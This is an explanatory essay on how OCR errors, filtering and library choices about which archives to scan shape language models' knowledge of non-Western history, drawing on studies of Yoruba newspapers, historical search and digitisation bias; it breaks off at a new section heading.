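# How OCR errors and the choice of archives shape what language models learn about non-Western history

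## How a printed page becomes training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. But the record of earlier politics is largely on paper, in books, newspapers and government files. It can reach a model directly only after a library has scanned it and optical character recognition (OCR) software has turned the page images into text. OCR makes mistakes, and libraries scan only part of what they hold. Both facts may shape what models learn about the political history of Africa, Asia, the Middle East, Latin America and the Pacific, though how much is disputed.

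Developers already train language models on large amounts of text from scanned books. In 2025 a Harvard team released the text of 983,004 library volumes. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) puts the collection at 242 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A follow-up paper, *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026), reports that at least three models have since been trained on it.

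Text from a newspaper page can be lost at any of five steps on its way into a language model: someone keeps the page, someone picks it for scanning, OCR reads it, engineers clean and filter the text, and a developer trains a model on what remains. The Nigerian National Archives in Ibadan hold issues from 1922 to 1925 of *Eko Akete*, a Yoruba newspaper that Adeoye Deniga founded in 1922, when Nigeria was under British rule. In September 2021, a small team began photographing old Yoruba newspapers there and at the University of Ibadan's Kenneth Dike Library. *Digitising old Yoruba newspapers at Kenneth Dike Library* (Obasola and Usman, 2024) describes the work frankly, including the imported laptops that malfunctioned within two weeks.

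### Keeping and choosing

Newspapers are hard to preserve. Publishers printed them on wood-pulp paper, which yellows in light because it contains lignin. By the time the Ibadan team opened the boxes, bookworms had also eaten parts of the text. Some boxes lacked issues for the year on the label. Gaps are hard to spot because publishers dated issues erratically. The weekly *Eleti Ofe*, for example, dated one issue 17 to 23 February 1924 and the next 19 February. Other African newspapers are in similar condition. On Global Collections (2020), a site where research libraries propose material for preservation, staff of the Library of Congress's Nairobi office described almost all of a set of newspapers from ten African countries as yellowed, brittle and worn out.

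Some history is lost because it was never written down. In *Silencing the past*, first published in 1995, the anthropologist Trouillot (2015) names four moments at which silences enter history: the making of sources, of archives, of narratives, and of "history in the final instance". The early Yoruba newspaper *Iwe Irohin* is an example of the first. The missionary Henry Townsend started it in 1859 and filled it with church and social news, though it also took strong positions against the slave trade. It did not report crime, so even a perfect scan would contain no reports of murder trials.

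Someone then has to choose what to scan. Kenneth Dike Library holds more than 50,000 volumes of old newspapers, about 5,000 of them in Yoruba, and could not afford to scan them all. Obasola and Usman explain why the project chose Yoruba papers rather than the oldest ones from every region of Nigeria. The European Research Council was paying for a project on Yoruba print, the papers were falling apart, Ibadan already held them, and moving brittle paper or overworked staff across the country made no sense. These are good reasons, but papers from Nigeria's other regions still went unscanned. Sometimes the people choosing are further away. Another proposal on Global Collections, to digitise sub-Saharan newspapers of 1800 to 1922 from British Library microfilm, relied on specialists at the British Library and major US libraries to pick the titles.

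Scanning a page does not by itself make it available to model developers. The Ibadan files went into the university's own repository, where the library controls access. Obasola and Usman concede that this may shut out readers elsewhere, but they regard the papers as a heritage that outsiders should not simply take. The British Library reports that copyright keeps a large part of a scanned collection of cheaply printed Bengali books offline, so readers have to visit its reading rooms to see them. "Archive selection" is a convenient name for all these decisions about what to keep, scan, make searchable and release.

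### Reading the page

OCR software first finds the blocks of text on a page image and puts them in order, then cuts them into lines and matches the shapes in each line to characters. Newer systems often give the image to a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text and writes out what the page contains. These models make different kinds of errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions repeated passages and text generated from an empty page.

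The team at Ibadan used ABBYY FineReader, a commercial OCR package. It had trouble with creases, blurred print, columns that bent into the margin, and Yoruba spelling, which relies on accents and dots under letters. Without these marks, the words for husband, hoe and vehicle are all spelled "oko". When the team searched the finished files using an English keyboard, the results were poor, which the team blamed on how the software rendered the Yoruba alphabet. The results improved with a Yoruba keyboard.

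OCR software can recognize every letter correctly and still scramble a text by misreading the page layout. OCR-D (2022), a German project on OCR for historical print, gives the example of a two-column page that the software treats as one column. The output joins each line of the left column to the line beside it in the right column. Newspapers are prone to this error because they have many columns.

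To measure errors, one needs ground truth, a transcription that people have checked against the page. The character error rate (CER) counts the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the OCR text into the ground truth, and divides by the length of the ground truth:

CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / characters in the ground truth

The word error rate (WER) is the same sum in words. Here is an invented misreading of a true sentence:

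> Ground truth: Deniga founded Eko Akete in 1922
>
> OCR output: Deniga foundcd EkoAkete in 1932

Three changes repair it: *c* back to *e*, a space between "Eko" and "Akete", and *3* back to *2*. The correct sentence has 32 characters, counting spaces, so the CER is 3/32, or about 9%. It has six words. "Founded" and "1922" are wrong, and the lost space spoils two more, since one word has vanished and the other has changed. That makes the WER 4/6, or 67%. (OCR-D divides by errors plus correct characters, which stops the rate from passing 100% when the software adds a lot of text. For this sentence the answer is the same.)

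Neither number shows which errors matter. Any reader can correct "foundcd", but a year misread as "1932" looks plausible and leaves the sentence with the wrong date. Errors like this are also the hardest to detect automatically. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane, 2026), which describes building a Tamil language model, reports that a word list failed to separate damaged text from clean text because OCR so often turned one real word into another.

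Ground truth is also expensive, and Gerber, Clausner and colleagues point out that libraries can produce it for only a tiny share of what they scan. Most projects instead rely on the confidence score that the OCR software gives its own output, which is a weak substitute. *OCR and its problems*, a guide for researchers, lists the highest-scoring pages in a set of 290,000 nineteenth-century newspaper pages, and they are blank. Pages scanned from microfilm scored lower than pages scanned from print, and front pages, which in that period were mostly advertisements, scored lower than pages in any other position.

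### Cleaning and filtering

Raw OCR text is full of page numbers, running heads and words split across lines, so engineers write programs to clean it up. Cargnelutti and colleagues cleaned the text of Harvard's books in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, which make up about 81% of the collection. They left the text in the other languages, well over two hundred of them, as the OCR software produced it.

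After tidying, the pages go through a quality filter, an automatic rule or model that drops text it scores as too poor for training. The simplest kind sets a cut-off on OCR confidence. The Beam pipeline, for example, discards any document whose average confidence is below 0.8. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built their training text mostly from Harvard's English books and kept only volumes scoring above 92 out of 100. The average for Harvard's whole collection, across all languages, was about 88, so a cut-off that high can exclude many books.

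Other filters look at the text itself. OCRoscope, a tool that *Common Corpus* (2025) describes, runs a language detector over short overlapping snippets and counts how many don't match the language of the whole document. Garbled snippets tend to be mismatched. But the detector covers only about 80 languages, and Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the score may be less reliable for the rest. A third approach uses a small language model to estimate how probable each passage is and discards the least probable. This favours text that resembles the small model's own training data, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes.

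Filters that rely on modern vocabulary can mistake old writing for OCR errors. Kumaresan and colleagues built a score for garbled Tamil from the vocabulary of modern web pages, and it marked 29% of a collection of classical Tamil texts as garbled. They stopped using the score on that collection only because they read a sample of the flagged texts and found old words rather than errors. It also matters how much text a filter removes at a time. The pipeline behind *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish text from before 1918, drops bad lines and keeps the rest of the document, since none of its scanned documents was mostly noise.

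Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, compare this work to archival appraisal, the process of judging which records are worth keeping. They cite studies in which quality filters disadvantaged writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas. Those studies cover modern text, not colonial newspapers, but a page of Yoruba with accent marks and misread letters would probably score badly on any of the filters above, however valuable it was to a historian.

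### Learning from what remains

The remaining text goes into a pretraining corpus, the material a model learns from before its developers tune it to follow instructions. The developers feed the model a run of tokens from the corpus. At each point, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. It repeats this for the whole corpus.

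How text splits into tokens depends on the language. Kumaresan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, a widely used Chinese model, uses an average of 9.44 tokens for a Tamil word and 1.35 for an English one. The same number of tokens therefore holds far less Tamil text than English.

Training lowers the model's "surprise" at the next token, which is −log₂ *p* bits if the model gives that token a probability *p*. Suppose the text so far reads "Deniga founded Eko Akete in" and the next token is "1922", treating the year as one token. If the model gives "1922" a probability of one in eight, the surprise is 3 bits. Training might raise the probability to one in two, which would lower the surprise to 1 bit.

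Training the model on the misread page makes "1932" more probable in the same way. This has little effect if a thousand other documents give the right date, but if only one other document mentions the newspaper, the model is trained equally on the right date and the wrong one. Facts that few documents in the corpus state therefore seem more vulnerable to OCR errors than famous ones. This is an inference from how training works, and real models may be less sensitive to such errors.

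Luo and colleagues found a hint that a language model can learn a fact from very little text. They trained a history language model, which is limited to text from before a set date, in this case the end of 1913. Yet the model gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. They found a likely source in a report on American mineral resources, which came from a series that began in 1882 and had passed the date filter. A passage in the report gives the date as 18 October 1918, while the model gave 27 November. If that passage was the source (the corpus may contain others), the model learned the year but not the day.

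A wrong date does more harm when the model states it with assurance. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right:

- A model answers 100 questions, says each time that it is 80% sure, and gets 80 right. It is well calibrated.
- A model answers the same questions, also says 80%, and gets 50 right. It is overconfident.

A model can know little and still be well calibrated, if its confidence drops where its knowledge runs out.

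### What "non-Western" covers

"Non-Western history" here means the history of societies outside Europe and the states settled mainly by Europeans. The label is rough and has been associated with condescending claims. Trouillot, for example, mocks scholars who suggested that some societies, "non-Western, of course", do not distinguish history from fiction.

Records of non-Western history often have little in common. Qing China (1644–1912) left court archives, local gazetteers and an enormous printed literature. If a model lacks information about a Qing official, there is a fair chance that paper records exist and that the gap comes from scanning, OCR or filtering. For many African polities before colonial rule, historians rely largely on oral tradition, archaeology and the writings of foreign traders, missionaries and officials. Better OCR cannot supply written records that never existed,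 and it may only make the foreign accounts easier to read. But Ethiopia and the Sahel have long manuscript traditions, and some Yoruba writers used an adapted Arabic script before the 1850s. Latin America's printed record is mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. Of these two languages, Harvard's clean-up handled only Spanish.

There are three broad positions on which of these losses matters most. The first is that transcription does, because OCR garbles the pages that are available, above all the names and dates on which political history depends. The second is that selection does, because a model cannot learn from a page that nobody kept, scanned or released, however good the software. The third is that scanned archives matter little either way, because models learn history mainly from modern web pages, encyclopaedias and scholarship. Little evidence ties a particular archive to a particular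 gap in a model's knowledge, so the debate relies on questions that researchers can test more easily. They can test whether OCR makes more errors in non-Latin scripts and on names, and whether those errors affect what a model learns from billions of words. They can also test whether models know less about the politics of these regions, whether their confidence falls accordingly, and whose account they repeat. Another question is whether the gap would close if developers reread the old scans with better software or libraries opened more of their collections.

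## The case that transcription errors matter most

The case for putting transcription first is that OCR errors tend to preserve the gist of a page but destroy its details, and political history consists largely of details such as who governed, who signed the treaty and in what year. For example, a letter to the editor of a Sydney newspaper discussed an expedition by "the Governor, M. de Saisset" through the north of New Caledonia, a French colony in the Pacific. OCR software turned "concerning" into "ooncernlug" and the governor's name into "M. de Siisseî". A reader can work out "concerning" but can't recover the governor's name from the sentence, and a search for "Saisset" will miss the letter.

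Archive selection can't explain that loss. A library kept the page, scanned it and put it online, but the name still disappeared in transcription. A quality filter might then discard the whole page because of its errors, and the transcription failure would look like a gap in the archive.

Most of the evidence for this position comes from digital humanities, the study of history and literature with computational tools. Researchers run the same analysis on two versions of a text, one from OCR and one that people typed or corrected, and see how much the results differ. Analyses that take OCR text as input are called downstream tasks.

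### What errors do to an analysis

The New Caledonia letter comes from a set of 30,509 newspaper articles that van Strien, Beelen and colleagues used in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks* (2020). Users of the National Library of Australia's website had corrected many of the articles by hand. The team sorted the articles into four bands by how closely the OCR text matched the corrected text, character by character, from above 90% in the best band to 70% or less in the worst. They then ran popular language software on both versions and treated its output on the corrected text as the right answer.

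| Task | Best band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling people's names | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Labelling places | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Linking neighbouring words grammatically | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Linking words more than five apart | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Articles that land in the matching topic | 42% | 20% |

The name and place scores are F-scores, which combine the share of names the software finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The grammar scores are the share of grammatical links that match the corrected text. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

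The fall to 0.09 matters a good deal for history. In the invented sentence "The governor, who had landed in May with two hundred men, deposed the chief," nine words separate "governor" from "deposed", and software that can't link them can't tell who deposed whom. Splitting a text into sentences, which many people regard as a solved problem, also went badly. A single wrong character could cut a sentence in two, and accuracy was surprisingly low even for articles that OCR had mostly read correctly.

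These scores probably overstate the OCR's accuracy. The team could compare only the words it matched between the two versions, which were 78% of words in the best band and 30% in the worst, so the scores exclude the most mangled words.

The topic figures need more caution. Topic modelling sorts articles into groups by the words they share. Van Strien and colleagues ran it on both OCR and corrected text, and even in the band with the best OCR, fewer than half the articles landed in the same group both times. But topic models can also give different results when run twice on identical text, and the team gave no baseline for that. The worst band was also much smaller than the best, at 1,495 articles against 11,461. OCR errors therefore probably explain only part of the mismatch. The greater concern for historians is that the topics from noisy text still looked sensible, and the usual quality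 scores for topic models did not reveal the difference.

*Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis* (Hill and Hengchen, 2019) examines a harder source, Eighteenth Century Collections Online (ECCO), which holds more than 200,000 works, mostly in English, published in eighteenth-century Britain. Its OCR came from black-and-white scans of microfilm, and nobody had adapted the software to the typefaces of the period or to the "long s", which looks like an *f*. A separate project typed a small part of the collection by hand, which gives researchers a clean version for comparison. On an average page, about 74% of the words in the OCR text were correct, and about 81% of the words in the typed version appeared in the OCR text.

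Hill and Hengchen then tried several analyses on both versions, including topic modelling and working out who wrote a text. According to van Strien and colleagues, most of the analyses gave good results when OCR quality was above 80% and very poor ones when it was below 70%. Between those levels, the result depended on the task.

No single threshold of OCR quality works for every grammatical feature. In *Effect of data quality on the automated identification of register features*, Liimatta (2023) counted dozens of features in the same two versions of ECCO and compared how far the counts diverged as quality fell. Counts of present-tense verbs stayed reliable until quality dropped below about 60 to 70%. Counts of clauses such as "I didn't know what it was" were too low even in the best OCR texts, and fell quickly as quality declined.

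Bad OCR inflated some counts. It produces many stray capital *I*s, which the software tagged as pronouns, so authors seemed to talk about themselves more as the scans got worse. Noun counts also rose, because tagging software usually labels an unrecognisable string as a noun. A researcher who knew nothing about the scans could easily mistake these increases for a change in how people wrote.

### Why averages survive and single facts do not

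The pattern in these results follows from some simple arithmetic. Suppose that OCR preserves 81% of words, as it did on Hill and Hengchen's average page, and that the errors fall at random. Software looking for one word finds it 81% of the time. If it needs two particular words side by side, such as a first name and a surname, the chance is 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%. For three words the chance is about 53%, and for five it is about 35%. To recognise a clause like "know what it", Liimatta's program needed a verb of saying or thinking, then a word like "what", then a third word of the right type. All three had to be legible. (Real errors cluster on bad pages, so more phrases survive overall than this sum suggests, and the losses fall heavily on the worst pages.)

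Suppose a historian wants to know which of two newspapers wrote more about parliament. One printed the word 10,000 times and the other 5,000 times. OCR loses 19% of the mentions in each, which leaves 8,100 and 4,050. Both counts are wrong, but the first is still twice the second. Comparisons like this stay accurate despite many errors because OCR loses the same share of mentions from each newspaper.

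Liimatta describes earlier work with colleagues on ECCO that combined many grammatical features into a few broad measures of style, such as whether a text tells a story. These measures were very similar in the OCR and typed versions, though many of the individual features were not. Strange, Wodak and Wood (2014), in *Mining for the Meanings of a Murder*, had similarly mixed results with newspaper coverage of a murder. According to a later review by Traub, van Ossenbruggen and Hardman, OCR errors made little difference to a comparison between two parts of the collection, but too much difference to a list of the most significant words of moral judgement.

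Averaging removes only random errors, and OCR errors often aren't random. In the same review, a Dutch historian of the Second World War points out that illegal newspapers from the occupation are much worse printed than legal ones because of the conditions in which people produced them. The archive's text of the illegal press is therefore likely to contain more errors, so word counts would understate how often those papers used a given word. The same could be true of underground and anti-colonial papers elsewhere, though this is an inference from how such papers were printed.

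The same split probably applies to training. A language model can learn from thousands of pages that colonial newspapers discussed taxes, just as a word count can draw on all of those pages. But facts about a district officer mentioned in only two newspapers are rare, like the founding date of *Eko Akete*, and each sentence about him has to preserve his name, his office and the link between them. People who think transcription matters most say that the political history of poorly documented places contains unusually many such facts.

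### Looking for one name

Search shows most clearly how transcription errors affect individual facts, because a search for a name misses garbled copies of it. *Impact Analysis of OCR Quality on Research Tasks in Digital Archives* (Traub, van Ossenbruggen and Hardman, 2015) describes an attempt to find the earliest mention of "Amsterdam" in the Dutch national library's newspaper archive, which holds more than 10 million pages from 1618 onwards. The task was difficult, as the researchers had expected.

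- A plain search gave 25 October 1642.
- A search for "Amfterdam", which allows for the long *s*, gave 27 July 1624.
- The team then used a sample of corrected pages to work out the software's commonest mistakes, and generated 23 more misspellings. The archive contained all but one of them, but none gave an earlier date.
- Reading the few remaining older pages by eye turned up a mention from 1619, in a sentence that the OCR had left out completely.
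- The oldest page in the archive, from June 1618, also mentions the city. The OCR text has "Amfterftam".

The plain search for one of the best-known names in the country was wrong by 24 years. The team succeeded only because so few pages were left to read, and they conclude that better but still imperfect OCR would not solve the problem for many research tasks. The software's confidence scores did not help either. In one instance of "Amfterdam", the wrong *f* had a higher score than the correct *m*.

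The researchers had also interviewed four historians, hoping for ideas about new analysis tools. Three called poor OCR a serious obstacle, and the three asked about more quantitative tools doubted that they would trust the numbers these produced. The team dropped the original plan and studied OCR errors instead. Four people is a tiny sample, but they were experienced users of such archives, and two said they had published work using methods they would no longer trust.

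How often does this happen to ordinary users? Chiron, Doucet and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of OCR errors on the use of digital libraries*, estimated it for Gallica, the digital library of the National Library of France. They compared 12 million characters of English and French OCR with corrected text. Then they matched the errors against 28 million searches that people had typed into Gallica over four months. This OCR was much cleaner than ECCO's, with errors in only about 2.5% of words, partly because the team left out passages too garbled to line up with the corrected version. Even so, they estimated that 7% of the search terms risked missing documents. (Later papers sometimes cite this as 7% of relevant documents, which is a different claim.)

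The average conceals a huge difference between words. The software misread the common French words "quelques" and "toujours" less than 1% of the time. It misread the surname "Connell" 31% of the time and "Fellowes" 66% of the time. Chiron and colleagues propose a formula for the risk that a search for a term *t* will fail:

risk(t) = Σ log(1 + f) / (log(r) × length²)

Here *r* is how often the term occurs in the collection, and *length* is its number of letters. The sum runs over every letter pattern in the term that OCR is known to confuse, such as *u* and *n*, and *f* is the frequency of that confusion. The risk is highest for short, rare words with many confusable letters. The team calls its results preliminary, but words with high risk scores tended to have high error rates.

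Errors in names matter because names are what people look for. Of the first 500 queries that Chiron and colleagues examined, 400 contained a name. Morocco was among the most searched places. "Djidjelli", a port in Algeria, was among the 100 most popular search terms, although only a few thousand of Gallica's more than 100 million documents contain it. Chiron and colleagues don't give an error rate for Djidjelli, but they count it among the terms that need particular attention, because the built-in dictionaries that help repair common words tend to leave out rare ones.

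A name that OCR often misreads can still come through correctly if it appears enough times. If OCR misreads "Fellowes" 66% of the time, a single mention has a 34% chance of being transcribed correctly. With ten mentions and independent errors, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or about 98%. Transcription errors are therefore most dangerous when a name is hard to read and few pages record the fact attached to it.

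This evidence leaves open whether errors in names cause the failures or merely accompany bad scans. Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues, in *Au-delà du CER et du WER* (2026), tested this by adding errors to clean text. They used about 40,000 encyclopaedia entries and 400 test queries, and swapped letters using a list of 107 common OCR confusions. One version put a single error in every name and left the remaining words intact, and another did the reverse.

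A standard keyword search of an undamaged collection scored about 0.39 on a scale where 1 means the best documents come first. Damaging every word except the names lowered the score to about 0.30. Damaging only the names lowered it to about 0.15, even though just 16% of the words in the documents were then wrong. The collection with damaged names had a far lower word error rate but was much less useful for search.

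Search software can partly compensate for errors in names. A "fuzzy" search, which accepts near matches, scored 0.34 when each name contained one error, but fell back to 0.15 with up to five errors per name. The experiment used artificial errors and modern documents, so the exact figures won't carry over to a colonial newspaper. But it does separate the effect of damaged names from that of bad scans in general, which is hard to do when comparing real archives.

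### When error rates mislead

If search performance can halve while the error rate stays low, then CER and WER are poor guides to how much OCR errors matter. *Bootstrapping AI* (Backer and Hyman, 2025) came to a similar conclusion by measuring how much correcting OCR text helps. It used the letters of Samuel Gompers, founder of the American Federation of Labor, about 20,000 of which volunteers had transcribed for the Library of Congress. Backer and Hyman ran Tesseract, a free OCR program, on 10,000 letters, trained small language models to turn its output into clean text, and tested the models on 1,000 other letters.

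Tesseract's average character error rate was 20%, and one of the best correction models, trained on transcriptions by a larger AI model, raised it to 30%. The median word error rate, however, fell from 24% to 16%. Backer and Hyman found the corrected letters much better when they read them than these figures suggested, so they also measured precision, the share of words in the corrected text that appear in the letter. The same model reached 93%, close to the 96% of the much larger ChatGPT-4o reading the page image directly. Software also identified people and organisations more reliably in the corrected text than in Tesseract's output.

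Backer and Hyman defend precision because historians expect sources to have gaps but can't tolerate fabrication. This makes some sense for language models too, since a missing date teaches a model nothing, which is better than teaching it something false. But precision doesn't penalize omissions, which is a serious flaw. A "correction" that deleted every difficult name would score very well, even though rare facts that depended on those names would be lost completely. Backer and Hyman also suspect that one of their two types of model was prone to fabrication.

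Transcribed text can be usable despite a high error rate, or unusable despite a low one. Newer OCR makes the second problem more pressing. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen OCR set-ups on documents from Uruguay's dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Vision-language models had lower error rates than older software, but sometimes replaced the words on the page with fluent, plausible ones, which are harder to spot as errors than a garbled string like "Siisseî".

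### Models that read noisy text

The studies discussed so far measured search engines and older language software. A modern language model might cope much better, because it can guess from context that "tbe" means "the". Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data*, using 50,079 questions about historical texts in English, French and German. A language model wrote the questions from corrected passages, and six open models released in 2024 answered them using either the corrected passage or the raw OCR.

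All six models did worse with raw OCR than with clean text. The share of replies that contained the expected answer fell by 16 to 23% in English, 19 to 22% in French, and 59 to 66% in German. The German OCR was far worse, with an average CER of 28%, against 12% for English and 5% for French. German scores were low even with clean text, possibly because the expected answers were longer and a reply had to contain them exactly.

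A measure of overall similarity in meaning barely moved. For French, it fell by less than 2%, while the share of replies containing the exact answer fell by about a fifth. In one example, a passage reported that a man had lost the sense of his leg, but a model given the raw OCR answered that "the fence of his leg is gone". Only the word "fence" was wrong, but it made the answer nonsense. An answer that got a governor's name wrong in the same way would also score well for similarity.

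Piryani and colleagues also tried having a model clean up the OCR before answering, using 500 questions in each language. This usually made the answers worse. In French, 52% of replies contained the right answer with the corrected passage, 41% with raw OCR and 30% with the model's own clean-up. English was a partial exception, as exact answers became more common after the clean-up. Correction helped with the Gompers letters, but Backer and Hyman had trained their models on thousands of examples from the same collection, while Piryani and colleagues used a general-purpose model without such training.

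Developers have released much stronger models since 2024, which may recover more from a damaged passage. But no model can recover a name from context if the context doesn't contain it. The best it can do is mark the name as illegible or find another copy.

### European languages, and reading versus learning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from European languages. Van Strien and colleagues describe earlier research as almost entirely on English, with some on French, and their own articles are in English. Piryani and colleagues deliberately left out languages with little digital text because models already handle them badly, which would make it hard to separate that weakness from the effect of OCR.

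Defenders of the position can reply that this makes their case stronger. Yoruba, Tamil and Amharic have fewer dictionaries and weaker software for repairing errors, so the same number of errors should do more harm. That is a plausible guess. Even among three European languages, Piryani and colleagues found that wrong letters did the most harm in English and French, while missing letters did more harm in German. A threshold like Hill and Hengchen's 70 to 80% therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for Arabic or Chinese. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to Latin America. It found that software reproduced between 22% and 85% of people's names exactly in the Uruguayan archive, depending on the program. But those pages are typewritten in Spanish, so the result can't be applied to other scripts.

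A better reply is that much of the record of non-Western politics is in European languages. The letter about New Caledonia is in English, and Djidjelli turns up in French documents. Names from colonised places are the kind of word that a European dictionary lacks. The Dutch newspaper archive's OCR software gave a word a higher confidence score if it appeared on a list of Dutch words, so a Javanese name in a Dutch colonial newspaper would presumably not get the higher score. None of these studies measured error rates for colonial names separately, so how much this affects them is still unknown.

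The more serious objection is that reading a noisy page is different from learning from one. In the question-answering study, a model had to answer from a single damaged passage, whereas in pretraining, clean copies of a fact may outweigh the damaged one. The studies of search and question answering therefore apply directly only when a chatbot searches a scanned archive while answering. In that case, it clearly risks missing the right page and misreading the one it does find.

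Only one of these studies involved anything like learning. Van Strien and colleagues started with a Word2Vec model trained on 4.5 billion words of historical books. Word2Vec is an older kind of language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. They trained the model further on newspaper articles, once with the OCR text and once with the corrected text, and compared which words each version placed close together. The two versions mostly agreed on a word's closest neighbours but diverged on more distant ones. They diverged more for articles with poor OCR, even though these came to only about 1.9 million words.

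This shows that OCR errors can change what a model learns from a small, specialised collection. It doesn't show that the model learned anything false, and Word2Vec doesn't store facts that one could query. Van Strien and colleagues thought that a model trained from the start on a large amount of OCR text might be robust to the errors. Such a model may learn that a word and its common misreadings mean the same thing.

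That kind of learning depends on repetition. A model can learn that "tbe" is "the" because both appear thousands of times in the same contexts. It can't do the same for "Siisseî" if the governor appears in only a few documents. Whether this matters in practice depends on how many clean mentions of such people exist elsewhere, in printed histories or on the web, which none of these studies measured.

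## The case that the choice of archives matters most

Studies of OCR errors can only examine pages that someone has kept, scanned and released. People who think archive selection matters most point out that the great majority of pages never reach that stage. Better software might recover a governor's name from a smudged scan, but it can't read an unscanned newspaper in Ibadan or one that nobody kept.

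Suppose libraries have scanned a tenth of the newspapers a country once printed, and OCR gets 80% of the words right. A computer can then correctly read 8% of the country's newspaper text. Perfect OCR would raise that to 10%, while scanning the remaining newspapers and using the same OCR software would raise it to 80%. This calculation overstates how much information is lost, because newspapers copied one another, so a fact in an unscanned paper may also appear in a scanned one. But newspapers were presumably least likely to copy each other's news of local politics.

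Trouillot made the general argument long before large language models existed. His four silences build on one another because each stage of making history can use only what the previous stage left. His main example was the Haitian Revolution, which he thought most Europeans found unthinkable even as it happened. Training a model adds more stages to this process.

In 2016 the historian Lara Putnam warned about search, one of the later stages. Searchable sources let historians follow a person or an idea across borders, often without knowing much about the places involved. But they can do so only where someone has digitised the sources, and they can easily forget the places where nobody has. In *The English Ink*, Sreedharan (2026) proposes adding a fifth silence to Trouillot's four, in which the fact is in the archive but the noise and scale of the collection bury it. This is close to the worry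 about rare facts in a pretraining corpus.

### How libraries and publishers choose

Cost and customer demand shape which newspapers are digitised, and the choice rarely involves anyone deciding that a country's history is unimportant. In 2018 ProQuest, which sells digitised newspapers to libraries, put the average cost of digitisation at 50 cents a page, so scanning a large newspaper of two or three million pages can cost more than a million dollars. ProQuest therefore picks titles that will sell in the United States, and ideally elsewhere too. Gale, a rival, said that some newspapers remain unscanned because its main customers, which are genealogists, libraries and research institutions, have shown no interest in them.

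Public libraries don't need to make a profit, but they have often used selection criteria that colonial newspapers tend not to meet. Both libraries and companies have usually passed over a title if they couldn't assemble a long run of issues, whatever its other merits. The newspapers in the Ibadan boxes have missing issues and erratic dates, so they would do badly by this standard.

Microfilming also affected which sources were digitised. Scanning from film is cheaper than scanning from paper, so many projects began with whatever librarians had chosen to film decades earlier. In *At Risk*, Smith describes a 2015 assessment that found most newspaper digitisation in the United States and Europe had used film. An unknown but probably large number of other titles remained at risk.

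Copyright also shapes the collections. Tanner's *How much newspaper content is digitized?* (2017) cites a 2012 survey in which 27 of 47 European libraries did not put digitised newspapers on the web if they were published after a cut-off date. Such rules favour the nineteenth century over the twentieth, which for much of Africa and Asia means more text from the period of colonial rule than from after independence.

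Even rich libraries have scanned only a small part of what they own. Tanner put the British Library's newspaper holdings at about 450 million pages, and the library had digitised roughly 18 million of them, or 4%, by 2017. The British Newspaper Archive, a subscription site built on the library's collection, has since passed 92 million pages, about a fifth of the library's newspapers.

### Comparing the scans with the press that existed

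To show that a collection is lopsided, one has to know what it was drawn from. *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this for British newspapers using a trade directory. Charles Mitchell first published his *Newspaper Press Directory* in 1846, partly for advertisers, and it listed each newspaper's price, place and declared politics. In a method they call an "Environmental Scan", the researchers turned the directories up to 1920 into data and linked them to the British Newspaper Archive, which had about 1,600 titles when they obtained its files in 2021.

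By one estimate, about 20% of the newspaper titles Britain once printed were in digital form by 2021. The proportion fell almost continuously for papers published after about 1860, because the press grew faster than the scanned sample. The sample also over-represented Liberal papers, whose share of the scanned titles was about 10 percentage points higher than their share of the press for most of the period. Conservative papers were over-represented to a lesser degree, while Neutral and Independent papers were generally under-represented by around 5 points.

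The team also used a single number for the distance between two sets of shares, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)

Here *p* holds each political group's share of the scanned papers, and *q* holds the shares in whatever they are compared with. The divergence is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't overlap. If a collection is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative and is compared with an even split, the averages *m* are 30% and 70%, the two sums are about 0.17 and 0.13, and the divergence is about 0.15. But if 10% of the newspapers ever printed were Liberal and 90% were Conservative, the same collection matches the real press and scores 0 against it.

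Beelen and colleagues compare scanned newspapers with three benchmarks: the press as printed, an equal share for each group, and a compromise that gives minority voices extra weight. The choice of benchmark would matter a great deal in an African colony where settlers owned most of the newspapers, because a scanned sample could match the printed press exactly and still contain hardly any African opinion.

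They also found that as the archive grew, its political mix moved closer to that of the real press. Early projects were designed for academics and favoured party newspapers. Later ones were aimed at people researching their families and towns, and added many more Neutral titles. So more scanning can reduce a bias, though the improvement stalled at times.

They also noticed that OCR errors turned up more often in the distinctive words of cheap newspapers than in those of expensive ones, perhaps because of the paper and ink. If so, cheap newspapers are at a disadvantage even after a library scans them, because less of their text is clean. The method is limited because it counts titles rather than issues, misses several suffragette papers that Mitchell left out, and works only where someone listed the press at the time.

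### One article in four copies

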